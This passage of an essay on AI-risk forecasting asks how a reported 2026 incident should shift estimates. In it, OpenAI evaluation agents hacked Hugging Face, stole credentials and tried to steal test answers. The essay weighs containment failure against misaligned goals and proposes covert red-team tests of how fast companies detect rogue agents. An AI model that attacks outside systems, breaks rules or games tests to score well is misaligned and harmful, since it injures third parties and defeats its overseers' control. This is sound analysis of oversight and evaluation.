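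If the attack and OpenAI's response do count, the concerned group made the better forecast, since it gave the event a 30% chance and the sceptics gave it 5%. But the median sceptic would still put the risk of existential catastrophe at only 0.20%, compared with 0.12% otherwise. The sceptics could be wrong about this kind of AI misbehaviour and still have other reasons to doubt that AI will destroy humanity.

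The incident doesn't by itself settle the question about evaluators. The agents stole credentials, which can be a useful resource, but that isn't the same as being able to copy themselves or resist being shut down. In a comment beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, one reader pointed out that resisting shutdown could mean very different things. An AI system might keep several copies running so that one can restart another, or it might have to infiltrate well-protected private computing clusters, which could take a team of human engineers.

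One sceptic, James, explained in 2023 why even a positive finding might not worry him. AI might have the three abilities only barely, or only in a test, and might never use them to harm anyone. People would also probably respond by improving their safeguards. James could say much the same about the attack on Hugging Face, but he could no longer say that such behaviour had occurred only in a test, because the agents attacked a real company.

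The incident falls far short of the study's thresholds for a disaster. The simplest threshold required an AI system to kill more than 10,000 people or do more than $10 billion of damage within three days. Accounts of the attack describe stolen credentials and an attempt to steal test answers.

### Containment failure or dangerous aims?

OpenAI described the incident in both fields' terms. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Three days later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) it marked "an important moment for AI safety". By late August, OpenAI was calling it a warning shot, according to Muncaster (2026, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*).

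If the incident was mainly a containment failure, the important facts are that the agents could reach outside systems and that OpenAI took at least a week to realise what they had done. Artem Dinaburg of Trail of Bits took roughly this view when he described the recent incidents as generally security incidents. Familiar remedies would apply, such as stronger barriers, fewer permissions and better monitoring. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, but he was talking about the company, so his statement doesn't settle what the agents were trying to do or why.

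If the incident was mainly a sign of dangerous aims, the important fact is that hundreds of agents attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, to do better on a test. Training may have taught them to value a good result more than the rules, the kind of problem alignment researchers have long described. A stronger barrier would have protected the company without changing what the agents were trying to do.

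Both interpretations can be true, and some people accept parts of each. Kapoor and Narayanan generally expect gradual change but were willing to call the 2026 incidents loss of control. Schneier, a security specialist, called for better defence instead of more attempts at control.

Further evidence could help decide between the two interpretations. Fortune reported that AI executives were demanding more details from OpenAI, including how the agent had rationalised its behaviour. If the agents' reasoning shows that they mistook Hugging Face for part of the exercise, clearer instructions might be enough. If they knew that the attack was forbidden and carried on, the problem is more serious. Researchers could also give the same models other tasks in a well-sealed environment and see whether they still try to break rules when cheating would help them succeed.

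One agent's refusal to take part suggests that the attack wasn't inevitable when these models were put in that test, although a single refusal among so many agents isn't very reassuring. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such behaviour. These would help both groups, since a containment failure and a badly trained model need different fixes.

In 2023, one concerned participant, Zoe, said that finding dangerous abilities by 2030 might make her slightly less worried, because it would mean that evaluators were doing their job well. The attack on Hugging Face provides little of this reassurance, because Hugging Face noticed and reported the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

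Evidence may widen the gap between the two groups' estimates even if they agree on how strong it is. Suppose they agree that an incident like this is one and a half times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Someone who started at 20% should then go up to about 27%, and someone who started at 0.1% to about 0.15%. The gap between them would grow from about 20 percentage points to about 27.

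We can't tell from the statements some catastrophe-focused researchers made in September how the 2026 incidents affected their estimates. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% while supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios didn't present Hubinger's figure or Paul Christiano's warning about losing control of superintelligence as a revised estimate. It pointed out that influential people in the field had expressed views similar to Hubinger's for years.

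A proper test would compare the same people's answers before and after the incidents. Two surveys have already collected the earlier answers. LEAP's ninth wave closed on 10 June, and the survey of national security practitioners closed on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face's disclosure. By asking the same people the same questions again, the organisers could see who had changed their estimates and by how much. They would also need to ask why, because a respondent might have been responding to the mathematical discoveries or a political event instead.

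### What each group could accept as reassurance

The concerned participants said that progress in understanding AI would reassure them most. Their median estimate would fall to 2% if experts of their own choosing accepted a theoretical solution to alignment. It would fall to 8% if researchers built a language model that never described violence, whatever anyone typed, and they could explain convincingly why it never would. Several participants said the explanation mattered rather than the behavior itself, because it would require a far better understanding of how language models work.

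Slower AI development would also lower the concerned group's risk estimate. Its median would fall to 9% after an enforced international pause of at least six months in research to make AI more capable, and to 10% if corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level. The group gave the pause a 5% chance of happening and the fall in investment a 12% chance.

Sceptics had little room to lower their estimates. A collapse in investment would lower the median sceptic's estimate from 0.10% to 0.05%, a pause would lower it to 0.09%, and a solution to alignment wouldn't change it. The sceptics may still have considered alignment useful, but thought that AI would probably remain under control without a complete theory, or that agreement among alignment researchers wouldn't prove that the theory worked.

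Some good news, such as very fast economic growth, would be ambiguous evidence about AI risk. Participants also considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. For the concerned group, this question was more informative than any question about 2030. But of all 22 participants, ten said such growth would make them more worried about existential catastrophe, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Such growth could show that people had learned to control very powerful AI, or that they had come to depend on AI they might later lose control of.

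Nobody has similarly measured what would reassure security-focused researchers, but their usual practice suggests they would want to see safeguards survive serious attacks. For example, an independent team could secretly place misbehaving agents inside an AI company and record how long the company took to find them. If OpenAI needed at least a week to find such agents in July 2026 and companies could find them within minutes a few years later, a security specialist would have good reason to lower their estimate of the risk from them.

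A catastrophe-focused researcher would ask whether the result still held for more capable agents, especially ones that could recognise a test. The team could repeat the exercise with each new generation of AI while keeping the defences the same. If companies caught the newer agents just as quickly, that would be evidence against the view that containment works only while AI's abilities are close to human. If detection became slower with each generation, security specialists would have a reason to worry about future systems, even if no agent had yet done serious harm.

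### Decades without a disaster

A long period without a disaster would reassure the concerned group much more than the sceptics, at least about the long run. We can estimate the effect from both groups' 1,000-year forecasts for the wider range of bad outcomes, from extinction to very low well-being.

Suppose humanity reaches 2100 without any of these outcomes. For the concerned group, the remaining possibilities are a bad outcome in later centuries, to which they originally gave 4%, and no bad outcome at all, to which they gave 60%. The later risk should therefore become 4 ÷ (4 + 60), or about 6%. The sceptics originally gave 32% to a bad outcome in later centuries and 70% to none, so the same calculation gives them about 31%. (Their medians add up to more than 100%, which makes this figure rough.)

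| Chance of at least one bad outcome by 3023 | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast in 2023 | 40% | 30% |
| If none has happened by 2100 | 6% | 31% |

If the years to 2100 passed fairly safely, the concerned group's risk estimate would fall by more than four-fifths. The sceptics' estimate would hardly change, because they had expected a fairly safe century and would learn little from it about the next. The people who had worried most about AI in 2023 would then be considerably more optimistic than the sceptics about the following centuries.

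If nothing terrible has happened by 2035 because AI still can't do what the concerned group fears, its members will have learned little about whether AI would be safe once it could. Twenty safe years alongside AI systems far more capable than people would be much better evidence. But a sceptic who relies on the lack of precedent can count every year without a catastrophe as weak evidence for a low estimate, whether or not AI has become powerful.

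Security researchers learn not to trust a system just because nobody has broken it yet, so they might find a record without incidents less convincing than superforecasters do. A security researcher would learn more from 10 years in which independent teams regularly attacked the safeguards on powerful AI and failed than from 50 years in which nobody tried.
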